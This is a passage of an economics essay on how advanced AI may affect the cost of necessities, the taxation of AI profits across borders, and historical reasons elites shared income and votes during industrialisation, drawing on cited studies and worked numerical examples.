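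The market research firm IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and a further 16.5% in 2027, to $682. In February it had forecast a rise of 14% for 2026. These averages overstate the increase for any particular phone, because manufacturers are also selling fewer cheap models. But the shift away from cheap models hurts people with little money. IDC expects companies to ship about 180 million phones costing less than $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. It expects iPhone shipments to fall by 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones.

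Unlike the supply of land, the supply of memory chips can grow. IDC expects the shortage to ease somewhat from the second half of 2028, although new factories will serve AI customers first because those customers are more profitable. Most people can keep an old phone for two more years, but a food or heating shortage of that length would be a disaster.

### Electricity near data centres

The evidence on electricity is more mixed. Households pay for the power they use and for a share of the lines and power stations. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $100 million and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so the fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the grid has spare capacity, the fixed cost falls to 8 cents. If the grid has to spend another $50 million to supply the data centre and spreads the cost equally over all the power it sells,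 the fixed cost rises to 12 cents.

Until recently, data centre growth seems to have often lowered electricity prices in the United States. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that this growth lowered the average household's electricity rate by 6% from 2019 to 2024. Simply comparing states could be misleading, since companies may build data centres where they expect power to stay cheap. The study therefore uses differences in data centre growth linked to a 1947 plan for interstate highways, which should have no other connection with recent electricity prices after controlling for population and the size of the economy. The link between the plan and data centre growth is fairly weak, so the conclusion that data centres did not raise rates is more convincing than the exact figure. They also warn that supply shortages could reverse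 the effect.

Wholesale prices, which utilities pay for power, have moved the other way. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimate in *Processing Power* that data centres have raised them by 2 to 6% on average nationwide, and could raise them by about 20% by 2028 with moderate construction or 50% with heavy construction and use. The model takes the supply of power in each hour as given, so these estimates leave out any power stations built in response to higher prices.

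The effect of data centres on electricity prices varies greatly by place. A Cornell University study estimated that they raised wholesale prices in 2025 by almost 20% in the southern Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas, but found no significant change in New York (CBS News, *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*). In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, household prices rose by more than 13% in a year, according to Fortune (2026), though Watten and colleagues found that the state's increases up to 2024 had been close to average.

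Households also pay to keep power stations available for peak demand. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, buys this capacity at auction, and the price rose roughly tenfold in two years. But Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions* cites a PJM estimate that this would add only 1.5 to 5% to some household bills.

The cost to households still looks modest. Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* describes a study of 42 utilities, which attributes about 4% of the rise in household prices from 2020 to 2025 to data centres. That would cost a family using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month an extra $1.70. The finding conflicts with the 6% reduction that Watten and colleagues report, but both effects are small next to the tenfold increase in the price test.

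The rules for sharing costs can matter as much as the shortage itself. The Cornell study attributes $8.25 billion of grid spending in 2025 to data centres, but the grids billed them only about $3 billion. It attributes less than $3.5 billion to households, which received bills for more than $16 billion because the formulas allocate costs according to past consumption. HEC Paris reports that a US House committee voted 52 to 0 in July to advance a bill that would make state regulators consider ways for data centres to pay their own costs.

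### What could keep necessities cheap

Energy is scarce today mainly because power stations and power lines take years to build. The sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface carries several thousand times as much energy as people use. If supply grew as fast as demand from machines, electricity would not have to become more expensive. Solar panels would compete with farms for some land, but putting them in deserts and on roofs would reduce that competition.

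Better food technology could further reduce the land needed to produce food. If indoor farms produced the same meals on a tenth of the land, rents could rise tenfold without adding to the cost of a meal. But indoor farms need a lot of power, so cheap food would depend on cheap energy.

A government could also reserve land for homes and farms, as planning laws already do in many places, but the country would give up whatever machines could have produced there. Alternatively, the government could let machines use the land and tax the rent, an option Growiec and colleagues discuss. If the tax took a fixed share of land rent, revenue would rise in proportion to rents, so the state would have more to give people just as their costs went up. It would need to protect homeowners, because a pensioner whose flat stands where someone wants to put a data centre could otherwise face a tax bill many times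 her income.

The choice of price index could matter even more. Suppose the rich do most of the spending, so that scarce goods make up only 3% of purchases in the whole economy. If scarce goods rose to ten times their old price and everything else fell to a tenth, as in the original example, an index based on all purchases would fall by 60%. A $50,000 payment linked to that index would drop to about $20,000, even though the basket poorer people used to buy had tripled in price. Linking the payment to a basket of needs would instead raise it to $153,500.

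People could still receive that money as cash. Trammell and Ho note that few proposals apart from universal basic services would restrict transfers to a list of necessities. But if a government wants to guarantee everyone a minimum amount of something, Song finds that handing it out directly uses the fewest resources.

### A flat in the right city

Some goods stay scarce however productive machines become, because their value depends on rank or location. If 300,000 households want to live in a district with 100,000 flats, two thirds of them have to live elsewhere, even if all of them are millionaires. Taller buildings would fit more households into the district, but most still couldn't live on the top floor.

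Astral Codex Ten expects land on Earth and authentic old artefacts to rise sharply in value if humanity spreads through space, but does not find unequal ownership of such prestige goods especially troubling. That seems right for paintings and penthouses. Unequal access to ordinary housing is harder to dismiss, because a family priced out of its city may also have to leave behind its friends, its doctor and the relatives who look after the children.

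Automation could make some cities cheaper, since many people pay high rents mainly to be near their jobs. Without jobs, they could move to a small town and live well on much less. Places people love for their beauty or company would stay expensive. A government could allocate some homes there with points that residents cannot sell, a system Song compares with a market. Equal points would give poorer people a fair chance of a home by the sea, but anyone who would rather have the money could not sell that chance.

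## Taxing AI income across borders

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, or nearly $15,000 for each of about eight billion people. The world could therefore already pay for everyone's basic needs, and with fast growth it could do so easily. But each government can tax only the income, sales and property within its reach, and much of the income from AI may go to people in a few other countries.

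### When the owners live abroad

In their model, Growiec and colleagues use ζ, a number between 0 and 1, for the share of a country's capital that foreigners own, and a similar number for the share of its AI. If the machines in a country earn $100 and ζ is 0.8, residents receive $20 before tax and $80 goes abroad.

Suppose a country of 10 million people produces $200 billion a year, or $20,000 per person. Wages are $20 billion and income from capital and AI is $180 billion, of which foreign owners receive 80%, or $144 billion. That leaves residents with an average of $5,600 each, including wages. If basic needs cost $5,000 per person, the state cannot cover them by taxing residents' capital and AI income alone, because even a 100% tax would raise only $3,600 per person. A 40% tax on all capital and AI income earned in the country, including the foreign owners' share, would raise $7,200 per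 person.

Foreign ownership can make such a country look more equal because the richest owners live elsewhere, but its residents as a group are poorer. In the model, it makes no difference to residents whether the missing income goes to foreigners or to AI systems that control their own earnings.

Many countries could end up in this position. Irwin and colleagues distinguish a "Compute North", which has the advanced chips, from a "Compute South", which must rent them. Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. The public funds that politicians proposed in 2026 would not change this, because they are national. Senator Sanders's fund would hold a 50% stake in companies that sell worldwide, but its cash payments would go to Americans.

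### Where a government can tax the profit

Suppose a hotel in Greece pays a company $100 for an AI booking agent. The software runs in a data centre in Sweden, and the company's shareholders live in the United States. Computing costs the company $60, leaving a $40 profit that any of the three governments might want to tax.

Sweden could tax the profit because the work happens there. But the company can have its Swedish subsidiary charge $63 for computing, so that only $3 of the profit appears in Sweden. The other $37 goes to the subsidiary that owns the model, and the company can put that subsidiary in a low-tax country. Irwin and colleagues note that multinationals already do this with software and other assets that have no physical location. If Sweden taxed the computing itself, the company could send the hotel's next request to a data centre in another country, whereas a car manufacturer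 would need years to move a factory.

The United States could tax the shareholders no matter where the software runs. This tax is harder to escape, particularly because the US taxes its citizens even when they live abroad. But the revenue goes to the country that already has the owners, and Greece and Sweden get nothing.

Greece could tax the sale. The hotel cannot move, and a tax on tokens or an ordinary consumption tax would apply wherever the company did its computing. But Greece gains at the company's expense only if the company absorbs some of the tax. In theory, a company with no running costs would absorb all of it. It already charges the price that brings in the most revenue, and that price is still the best one if the company keeps only 97% of the revenue. AI companies have large computing costs, so they would probably raise prices somewhat. After Britain introduced a 2% tax on digital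 services in 2020, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers and Google added a 2% surcharge to advertisements, according to Townhall's *Brussels’ Spending Ambitions Are No Excuse to Tax American Innovation* (2026), a column opposing such taxes.

A sales tax also depends on customers having money to spend. In the country where residents have $5,600 each, it would mostly move money from one resident to another.

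### The 15% minimum tax

In 2021, governments negotiating through the OECD agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. If a group reports $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, that country can collect the missing $10 million itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. By October 2025, more than 65 countries had begun to apply the agreement, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, in *ΟΟΣΑ*.

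The Trump administration objected that other countries could use these rules to tax profits American companies made in the United States. In May 2025 Congress considered extra taxes on people and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes", according to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*. The other G7 governments conceded in June, and Congress dropped the proposal. On 5 January 2026 more than 145 countries agreed that US-based groups could opt out of top-up taxes, except those collected by the country where the profit arises. These groups still owe US minimum taxes, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury announces U.S. exemption from global minimum business tax* (2026).

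At the start of 2026 the United States was the only country with this exemption. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* raises the possibility that foreign companies will move their headquarters to the United States to benefit from it. But the minimum tax is still in place, and in September the OECD published rules for countries to review one another's laws.

The exemption matters a great deal for AI because many leading developers are American. If one of them reports its profits in a country with no top-up tax, only the United States can collect the difference under these rules. Greece would gain little from the minimum tax even without the exemption, because it would be last in line to collect.

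The 15% rate is also low for a state that wants to replace wages. If capital received 90% of national income, taxing all of that at 15% would raise 13.5% of national income, about two thirds of what OECD countries now spend on social policy. A state could charge more, but others could still undercut it down to 15%. They can also compete with subsidies, and the January agreement allowed more tax breaks tied to spending on things such as research. An OECD review of 92 jurisdictions found that, despite pressure on their budgets, governments mostly avoided large tax increases in 2025 while offering incentives for investment (Nordqvist 2026, *OECD finds tax reforms favor investment while budget pressures grow*).

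### Digital services taxes and tariffs

Another OECD plan would have let the countries where customers live tax part of the largest multinationals' profits. The consultancy A&M Tax reports that the plan made no progress in 2025 and that the deadlines for signing and ratifying it have passed. In October 2026 the countries involved asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy (Pinner 2026, *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*). Governments are also still negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations, where poorer countries have more influence.

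More than a dozen countries have introduced digital services taxes, which take a percentage of large companies' revenue from local users. France has charged 3% since 2019, and some of its lawmakers want 6%. Because these taxes fall on revenue, companies cannot avoid them by moving profits abroad, but they take a larger share of profit from companies with lower margins. A 3% tax takes 60% of the profit of a company with a 5% profit margin, and 7.5% of the profit of one with a 40% margin. An AI company would have to pay even if it were losing money.

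On 21 November the president of the European Council, António Costa, proposed an EU-wide 3% tax covering online advertising, digital marketplaces and income from users' data. The European Commission estimates that it would raise €5.9 billion a year without AI companies, and is considering whether to include them, according to InfoCom's *Διατλαντικές αντιδράσεις στον προτεινόμενο ψηφιακό φόρο της ΕΕ* (2026). The estimated revenue is about €13 per person in the EU. A version from the European Parliament could raise up to €25 billion, or roughly €55 per person, according to Euronews' *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually* (2026). EU leaders are due to discuss Costa's proposal at a summit starting on 17 December. All 27 governments must agree to the tax, and Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, opposes it. TechCentral.ie's *White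 House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* lists Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands as reluctant too.

The US government opposes even these small taxes. In June, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). Such a threat can work even if it is unlikely to be carried out. Suppose a digital tax would raise $1 billion a year, and a 100% tariff would cost the country's exporters $20 billion. A 5% chance of the tariff would cancel the expected gain.

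Carrying out the threat immediately could be difficult, because in February the Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The administration has since relied on a law that requires an investigation first. In November it used that law to propose tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods in a separate dispute over industrial overcapacity, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*. France has kept its tax for seven years despite repeated threats, including one of a 100% tariff on its wine.

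Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries should act in groups, since a large market is harder to punish. They point out that the EU passed its data protection law and its AI Act despite American opposition. But no single EU government could veto those laws, whereas Ireland alone can block an EU tax.

### Whether competition punishes generous states

If one country taxes AI heavily to support its people and its neighbour doesn't, investors may build next door instead. The neighbour may then grow faster and eventually be able to afford a stronger army. Governments that expect this might cut taxes and benefits before any company has moved.

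The formula for output that Barnett uses, AL^aK^b, gives an idea of how much capital a small country could lose. Investors keep adding capital K until their return after tax equals what they can earn abroad. If only this country taxes capital, at a rate τ, it ends up with a fraction

(1 − τ)^(1/(1 − b))

of the capital it would have had without the tax. Here b is the capital share of income. With a 20% tax, the results are as follows.

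| Capital share | Capital that remains |
|---|---|
| 40% | 69% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 11% |

Today, capital stays in high-tax countries partly because it needs their workers. When some of it leaves, the rest has more workers per machine and earns a higher return, so the outflow stops. Once machines need few workers, capital leaving a country raises the return on what remains much less, so automation could make tax competition much more intense than it is now.

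The calculation assumes that all capital can move, that the tax falls on normal returns and that other countries charge nothing. If every other country charged 15%, a country with a capital share of 90% that charged 20% would keep 55% of the capital it would have had at the common rate. This is still a large loss for a tax difference of five percentage points, but even a modest international minimum could help considerably.

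Generous payments could also slow a country's growth even if no capital moved abroad. Suppose two rivals each grow by 20% a year when they reinvest all their income, and one starts to spend 21% of its income on payments for basic needs. If the payments stay constant in real terms, that country's economy never falls more than 21% behind its rival's, because the payments soon become a trivial share of its income. If the payments always take 21% of income, its growth falls to 15.8%, and its economy is half the size of its rival's after 20 years and a sixth of the size after 50.

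If the rival spent 5% of its income on its army, the country with constant payments could match it by spending at most 6.3% of its own. The country whose payments keep up with income would need to spend about 10% after 20 years and 30% after 50. Covering basic needs is therefore unlikely to make a country lose an arms race, but paying out a fixed share of its income through decades of very fast growth could. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, since the rival's owners would also consume some of their income. A country with allies or nuclear weapons may also not need to match its rival's spending.

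There are also good reasons to expect less tax competition than the table suggests. The United States and China have most of the AI supply chain, so investors who want the best chips cannot build just anywhere. An agreement between the two governments would cover much of the industry, although they are also the two most worried about each other's military strength.

Power stations and finished data centres can't move either, and sites with spare electricity are scarce. Britain, where developers already face long waits for a grid connection, could charge a lot for a place in the queue. But the chips in a data centre need replacing after a few years, and the owner can put the new ones in another country. A state that taxes existing data centres heavily may get plenty of revenue at first and lose most of it within a decade.

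If a generous state relied on a tax on local sales, investors would have little reason to leave, though some rich residents might move away to spend their money elsewhere.

Tax competition has not destroyed welfare states so far. Tax revenue in OECD countries was at a record high in 2024, after decades in which capital moved freely between most of them. But only a small part of that revenue came from corporate income tax, and most of the rest came from workers and shoppers, who seldom move to avoid taxes. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that high taxes drive innovative companies away, but the main study they rely on is about where inventors move, so it is weak evidence about where companies will put data centres.

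### Sharing across borders

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed a windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they exceeded a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. At today's output that threshold would be $1.2 trillion a year. A company that made a profit of $3 trillion in a year and had promised 20% of everything above the threshold would owe $360 billion, or about $45 for each person in the world.

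The promise is cheap to make early, because each company knows that it will probably never earn that much. Companies are also easier to persuade before anyone knows which of them will win. But a company could avoid paying by reinvesting its income so that it reported little profit, and a competitor that had made no promise could grow faster.

No leading AI company has publicly adopted the clause in its original form. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns and direct anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. The closest recent equivalent is Anthropic's plan for a Public Benefit Fund, because the board could add shares as the company's value rises. The plan does not guarantee money to people in poor countries.

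An internationally funded basic income would be much larger. Growiec and colleagues write that a basic income would probably need international coordination, because owners could otherwise move their capital out of the countries that fund it. They cite Benzell and Ye (2024), who simulate the effects of transformative AI around the world. Paying eight billion people $2,000 a year would cost $16 trillion, or 13% of world output. After ten years of 20% annual growth, it would cost about 2% of world output.

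Even 2% would be far more than rich countries have been willing to give. The OECD's group of aid donors gave about 0.33% of their national income in 2024, less than half of the 0.7% target the United Nations adopted in 1970. Any fund would also depend heavily on the few countries where AI owners live. If one of them supplied 40% of the money and withdrew, everyone's payment would fall by 40%.

A state that owns AI might still agree to share the income if it needed something in return. Other countries have minerals, sites for power stations, and companies that make chips or chipmaking machines. They could also refuse to join an agreement to limit dangerous AI unless they got part of the income. A leading state might also pay others to accept the cap on robots and compute that Larsen and co-authors propose. It might also share because it feared war or mass migration, although a rich state might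 find it cheaper to close its borders. All these reasons are strongest now, while AI companies still depend on foreign suppliers and nobody knows which country will end up ahead.

Countries without AI companies could also buy shares in foreign ones before their own wages fall. Growiec and colleagues leave income from foreign assets out of their model, but it would offset some of what a country loses to foreign owners. But poor countries have little money to buy shares, and the state where a company is based can cut off foreign shareholders. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. A country that had not invaded another would be in less danger, but its citizens' income would still depend on good relations with a foreign government they could not vote out.

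## Why owners and rulers shared income and votes in the industrial age

In 1830 at most 3% of England's population could vote. Most members of Parliament were landowners, merchants or industrialists, and they had little reason to tax themselves for anyone else's benefit. A century later nearly every British adult could vote, and the state paid for schools, pensions and unemployment benefits. Taxes had risen from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927. Elites in much of Europe gave up power and money in the same period, often without a revolution. If they did so because they needed ordinary people's work, the owners of AI may not do the same.

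### Promises made under threat

A ruling class that fears a revolt would rather offer money than give up power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain why offering money was often not enough. The poor can threaten a revolt only at certain times, such as after a lost war or during a slump. The rich will make generous promises then, but they gain by breaking them once the threat has passed. The poor know this, so they do not believe the promises. Economists call this a commitment problem. Extending the vote solves it because the poor then make up most of the electorate and can set taxes themselves, even when they cannot threaten a revolt.

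Suppose the average income is 100. The poor are 90% of the population and earn 50 each, so the rich earn 550 each. A successful revolt destroys 30% of output, and the poor share the rest, getting 70/0.9 = 77.8 each. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model every revolt succeeds, so the poor will revolt unless they expect at least 77.8 each without one.

Real revolts can fail. If a failed revolt leaves the poor with nothing, and p is the chance of success, revolt pays on average when 77.8p is more than 50, or when p is above about 64%. In general, revolt pays if

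p > λy / (μY),

where λ is the poor's share of the population, y their income, Y the average income and μ the fraction of output that survives. If the poor earned only 25 each, a 32% chance would be enough. Most people would want better odds than this before risking everything, and each might prefer to stay at home while others fought. The model avoids that last problem by assuming that the rebels can exclude anyone who did not take part.

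Now suppose a revolt has an 80% chance of success, which makes it worth 62.2 to each poor person. The rich offer to tax all incomes at 60% and share the revenue equally. (In this example, a higher rate would drive people into untaxed work.) Each poor person would then receive 80, but only in years when a revolt was possible. In other years the rich would stop paying and the poor would be back at 50. If q is the chance that a revolt is possible in any given year, and people value next year's income at β = 0.95 times this year's, the promise is worth as much as a steady income of

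80 − 30β(1 − q).

| Chance that revolt is possible in a given year | Value of the promise as a steady income |
|---|---|
| 10% | 54 |
| 25% | 59 |
| 38% | 62 |
| 50% | 66 |
| 100% | 80 |

Below about 38%, the promise is worth less to the poor than a revolt, so the rich have to extend the vote. The poor then choose the 60% tax every year. The rich keep 280 each instead of 550, but resisting a revolt that had an 80% chance of succeeding would leave them with 110 on average, even if a failed revolt did them no damage.

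Workers who pose a threat nearly all the time may get money but no political power, because the threat forces the rich to keep paying them either way. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced social insurance early but became a full democracy only in 1919. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote sooner.

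The argument depends on the rich being unable to take the vote back. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions removed 2.8 million men from the electorate in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that excluding people becomes harder once they have the vote and have formed parties.

Rulers can also use force. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) adds this option to the model, and the elite chooses repression if it would lose less that way than by sharing power. People without jobs can still revolt, and they have less to lose once their wages are gone. But their chance of success could collapse if governments no longer needed human soldiers and police.

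The pace of automation might also affect whether people revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova 2026) estimates that a sharp fall in living standards makes people willing to revolt for roughly four to nine years, until they get used to being poorer. If the decline is slow enough, they never become willing. The estimate is speculative because it takes the speed of adjustment from surveys of life satisfaction, which may have little to do with revolt. If it is right, people would resist a gradual loss of wages less than a sudden one, even if they ended up equally poor.

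### Riots, reform and revolutions abroad

Some politicians openly said they supported reform out of fear. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's Reform Act of 1832, opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". In Sweden, the Conservatives blocked full male suffrage in 1917 and gave in a year later, when workers' protests and the revolutions in Russia and Germany made an uprising seem possible.

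Such cases could be misleading, because historians can find unrest before almost any reform. Aidt and Franck therefore compare different places in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began smashing threshing machines, which took work from them, and burning barns and haystacks. These Swing riots, named after the mythical Captain Swing whose signature appeared on threatening letters, spread along the roads to much of southern England. The worst riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was effectively a referendum on reform.

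Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. They then compared constituencies with similar voting records and found that each additional riot raised the share of seats won by reformers by 0.47 percentage points. Reformers' overall share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. The riots account for about 5 points of that rise by their simplest method, and for most or all of it by others. Riots more than 50 km away made no difference, and the number of local riots was unrelated to the result of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them happened. So it seems unlikely that the rioters had simply chosen places that already favoured reform.

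The rioters gained little. Troops put down the riots, and the Reform Act gave the vote to better-off householders and tenant farmers, which raised the electorate from 2–3% to 4–6% of the population. Existing voters were frightened, and they shared the vote with the middle class partly to keep it from joining forces with the poor.

Votes in Parliament give a different result. In March 1831, before that election, the reform bill passed a crucial vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck compare members' votes with events in the places they represented. Rural riots had no influence and violent unrest in towns had some, but petitions and peaceful meetings had more. Members also tended to support the bill if their county would gain seats. Because the bill passed by a single vote, each of these influences was probably large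 enough to decide the result. Fear may have influenced voters who had seen the riots more than politicians, who mostly lived elsewhere.

Aidt and Jensen test the theory across Europe from 1820 to 1938. Unrest at home may have the same causes as reform, so they count revolutions abroad, which could frighten rulers and encourage their opponents. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king followed news of revolution spreading across central Europe and made concessions before the revolution reached Copenhagen. On average, one more revolution abroad went with a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a suffrage reform by 75%, so a 5% chance of reform in a given year would become about 8%. News of a revolution may also have spread democratic ideas, and this test cannot fully separate their effect from that of fear.

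Similarly, riots caused by drought in Africa raised the chance of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points, according to Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015). Because politicians do not cause drought, it is useful for testing whether riots lead to democratic change.

Russia fits the theory less well. In 1864 the tsar created local assemblies with power over taxes, schools and health care, and fixed the number of seats for peasants in each district. Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, find that peasants got fewer seats where they had rebelled more often, as Acemoglu and Robinson would predict. If frequent unrest makes rulers keep paying, it should also have helped peasants most in districts without an assembly, but Dower and colleagues found the opposite when they looked at the growth of rural schools.

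Concessions can also make unrest worse. The tsar freed the serfs in 1861 partly because he feared a revolt, but *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, 2013) documents a large increase in disturbances among former serfs afterwards. Many had expected much more land than they got, and the government had left the details of the reform to local nobles, who arranged them in their own favour.

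Frightened governments have sometimes handed out property instead of votes. After the Second World War, with communists winning in China, South Korea redistributed about half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. Both stayed authoritarian for decades. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that land reform removed much of the pressure for democracy by letting the poor build wealth. A government that gave everyone shares in AI companies might calm the public in the same way, without giving people any more say over whether they could keep those shares.

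### Strikes, skills and social insurance

Workers could also press their demands without a revolution, by going on strike. Suppose a factory makes a profit of $10,000 a day and its workers want a raise that would cost the owner $1,000 a day. A strike of 25 working days costs the owner $250,000, as much as the raise would cost in a year of 250 working days. An owner who expects the strike to last that long may well prefer to settle. Workers lose their pay during a strike, which is why unions build up strike funds.

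Strikes could win political rights too. In April 1893 Belgian workers went on strike for the vote, and within about a week parliament gave it to all adult men, though richer and better-educated men received extra votes. In 1902 another general strike, this time for equal votes, failed. Strikes still win concessions over technology. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that stopped studios from treating AI-generated text as source material, according to Dorrell.

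The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi based a theory of the welfare state on this kind of strength. Capital gives each owner a good deal of power. A single worker has very little, but workers are numerous and can combine their strength in unions and political parties. Korpi called these assets power resources. In his account, welfare states became most generous where unions enrolled most workers and allied parties governed for long periods. The main example is Sweden, which Social Democrats led almost without a break from 1932 to 1976.

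A comparison of three countries fits this account. The Gini coefficient for income before taxes and benefits was almost the same in the United States, Britain and Finland in 2019, at 0.505 to 0.512. After taxes and benefits it was 0.395 in the United States, 0.366 in Britain and 0.273 in Finland, according to figures that Ova cites. About 10% of American employees belonged to a union, compared with nearly a quarter in Britain and almost 60% in Finland. Three countries prove little, and they differ in many other ways. Ova warns that pensions distort the pre-tax figures. But the comparison shows that similar market economies can redistribute very different amounts.

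If labour loses its value, the first thing workers lose is the leverage of a strike, as in the example of the bakery that runs itself. Unions would also lose the dues that pay for their staff and campaigns. People would still have their numbers and votes, and a party could organise those without jobs, but it would have one less way to put pressure on owners.

Employers had their own reasons to support some social spending. A machinist who can read a technical drawing makes fewer expensive mistakes, and a worker who is treated for an illness returns to work sooner. The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav found that British members of Parliament were more likely to support the Education Act of 1902 if they represented areas whose industries needed more skilled workers. The share of ten-year-olds in school had already risen from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Acemoglu and Robinson credit this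 rise mainly to wider voting rights, since it followed the reform of 1867. Prussia, however, had made schooling compulsory in the eighteenth century, long before ordinary people had any say in government.

Employers' interest in skilled, healthy workers would weaken more than any other motive for sharing if machines did the work. A business owner with no employees would benefit from better schools only as a parent or neighbour. Employers also never had much reason to support people who could not work, so this motive helps explain schools and sickness insurance better than it explains pensions for the very old.

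Germany's social insurance laws combined several of these motives. Under Chancellor Otto von Bismarck, the government introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and old-age and disability pensions in 1889. It had banned socialist organisations in 1878, and the ban lasted until 1890. Bismarck hoped the insurance would make workers loyal to the state and draw them away from the socialists. Workers paid two thirds of the contributions for sickness insurance, so the system was not simply a gift from the rich.

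The policy failed to weaken the socialists, whose share of the vote rose from less than 8% in 1878 to almost 20% in 1890 and 35% in 1912. But the insurance outlived Bismarck, the empire and two world wars. An undemocratic government can therefore create lasting protection, at least when it faces a strong labour movement and an economy that needs its workers. Other rulers refused to make concessions in time. Ova gives the example of Russia before 1917, where the refusal ended in revolution.

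### Elites who wanted more voters

Some scholars think elites widened the vote because they expected to benefit. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico describe a divided elite, most of whom are tired of a system in which politicians buy support with favours.

Suppose a town has 100 voters and £1,000 to spend. A politician can win by paying 51 voters £19.60 each, even if a clean water supply costing the same £1,000 would be worth £15 to every resident. If 1,000 people can vote, the politician needs 501 of them and can offer each only £2, so promising clean water becomes the better way to win. The original voters gain too. Each had roughly a 51% chance of being paid under the old system, so they could expect about £10 on average, while the water is worth £15.

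Lizzeri and Persico argue that public spending and party competition in nineteenth-century Britain fit this pattern. Automation would not remove this reason for sharing power, because the theory does not depend on anyone's labour. But that reason holds only if the elite wants public goods that it cannot get more easily another way. Owners of AI might still want clean air and protection from epidemics. They would have less reason to want a pension system, and they could buy clean water for their own district.

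In another version, elites share power because they cannot pay for something alone. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* groups such explanations as collective-action theories. A king who needs a larger navy, for example, may give merchants seats in parliament in return for their taxes. This motive would disappear if a few owners received nearly all the income, since nobody else would have much to contribute.

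The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels put more weight on groups that were becoming rich. Manufacturers and professionals were gaining wealth but had little influence over the landowners who ran the state and could tax or seize that wealth. They demanded the vote to protect their property. On this view, economic growth can lead to democracy even when the poor pose no threat, because it creates new groups with property to protect.

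Acemoglu and Robinson object that the middle class often did not want to extend the vote to people poorer than themselves. Lord Elcho, a British politician who opposed reform in the 1860s, warned that democracy would enable "the poor to tax the rich". But this objection is stronger against a theory of how everyone got the vote than against a theory of the first steps towards that. If Ansell and Samuels are right, people with shares or houses would still have a reason to defend representative government after their wages had disappeared. People with neither would depend on property owners to include them, which nineteenth-century property owners were slow to do.

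Party competition may also have widened the vote. In 1867 a Conservative government passed a reform more radical than the one the party had helped to defeat a year earlier. Benjamin Disraeli, who steered it through the House of Commons, may have hoped that new voters would be grateful. The electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, but the Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson add that the number of voters rose by 145% in the towns but by only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest. They conclude that both parties saw reform as inevitable after large protests, and that each wanted to control the details. Whatever Disraeli's motive, parties can compete for the votes of people without jobs. Once nearly everyone can vote, however, parties have few people left to add and can compete only by offering more to existing voters.

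### Shared risks and moral causes

The historian Peter Baldwin points out that farmers, shopkeepers and office workers also grew old and fell ill, and that they supported social insurance when they expected to benefit from it. He therefore doubts that the welfare state was mainly a victory of workers over owners. Denmark introduced pensions in 1891 with strong support from farmers, who wanted them funded by taxes because they would have had to pay part of any employer contributions. In Baldwin's account, generous systems depend on a large group of people who face similar risks, whatever their class.

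AI could create such a group. If lawyers, programmers and lorry drivers all think they may lose their jobs within ten years, they all have an interest in insuring against it. But people agree to share a risk most readily before they know who will suffer. Suppose each of 100 families has a 30% chance of losing an income of $50,000. Full insurance would cost each family $15,000. Once 30 families have lost their incomes, the other 70 would have to pay about $21,400 each to replace them, and would get only protection against future losses in return. The largest owners of AI companies might never face this risk. Baldwin's account is therefore a good reason to set up protection early, while most people are still uncertain about their own future.

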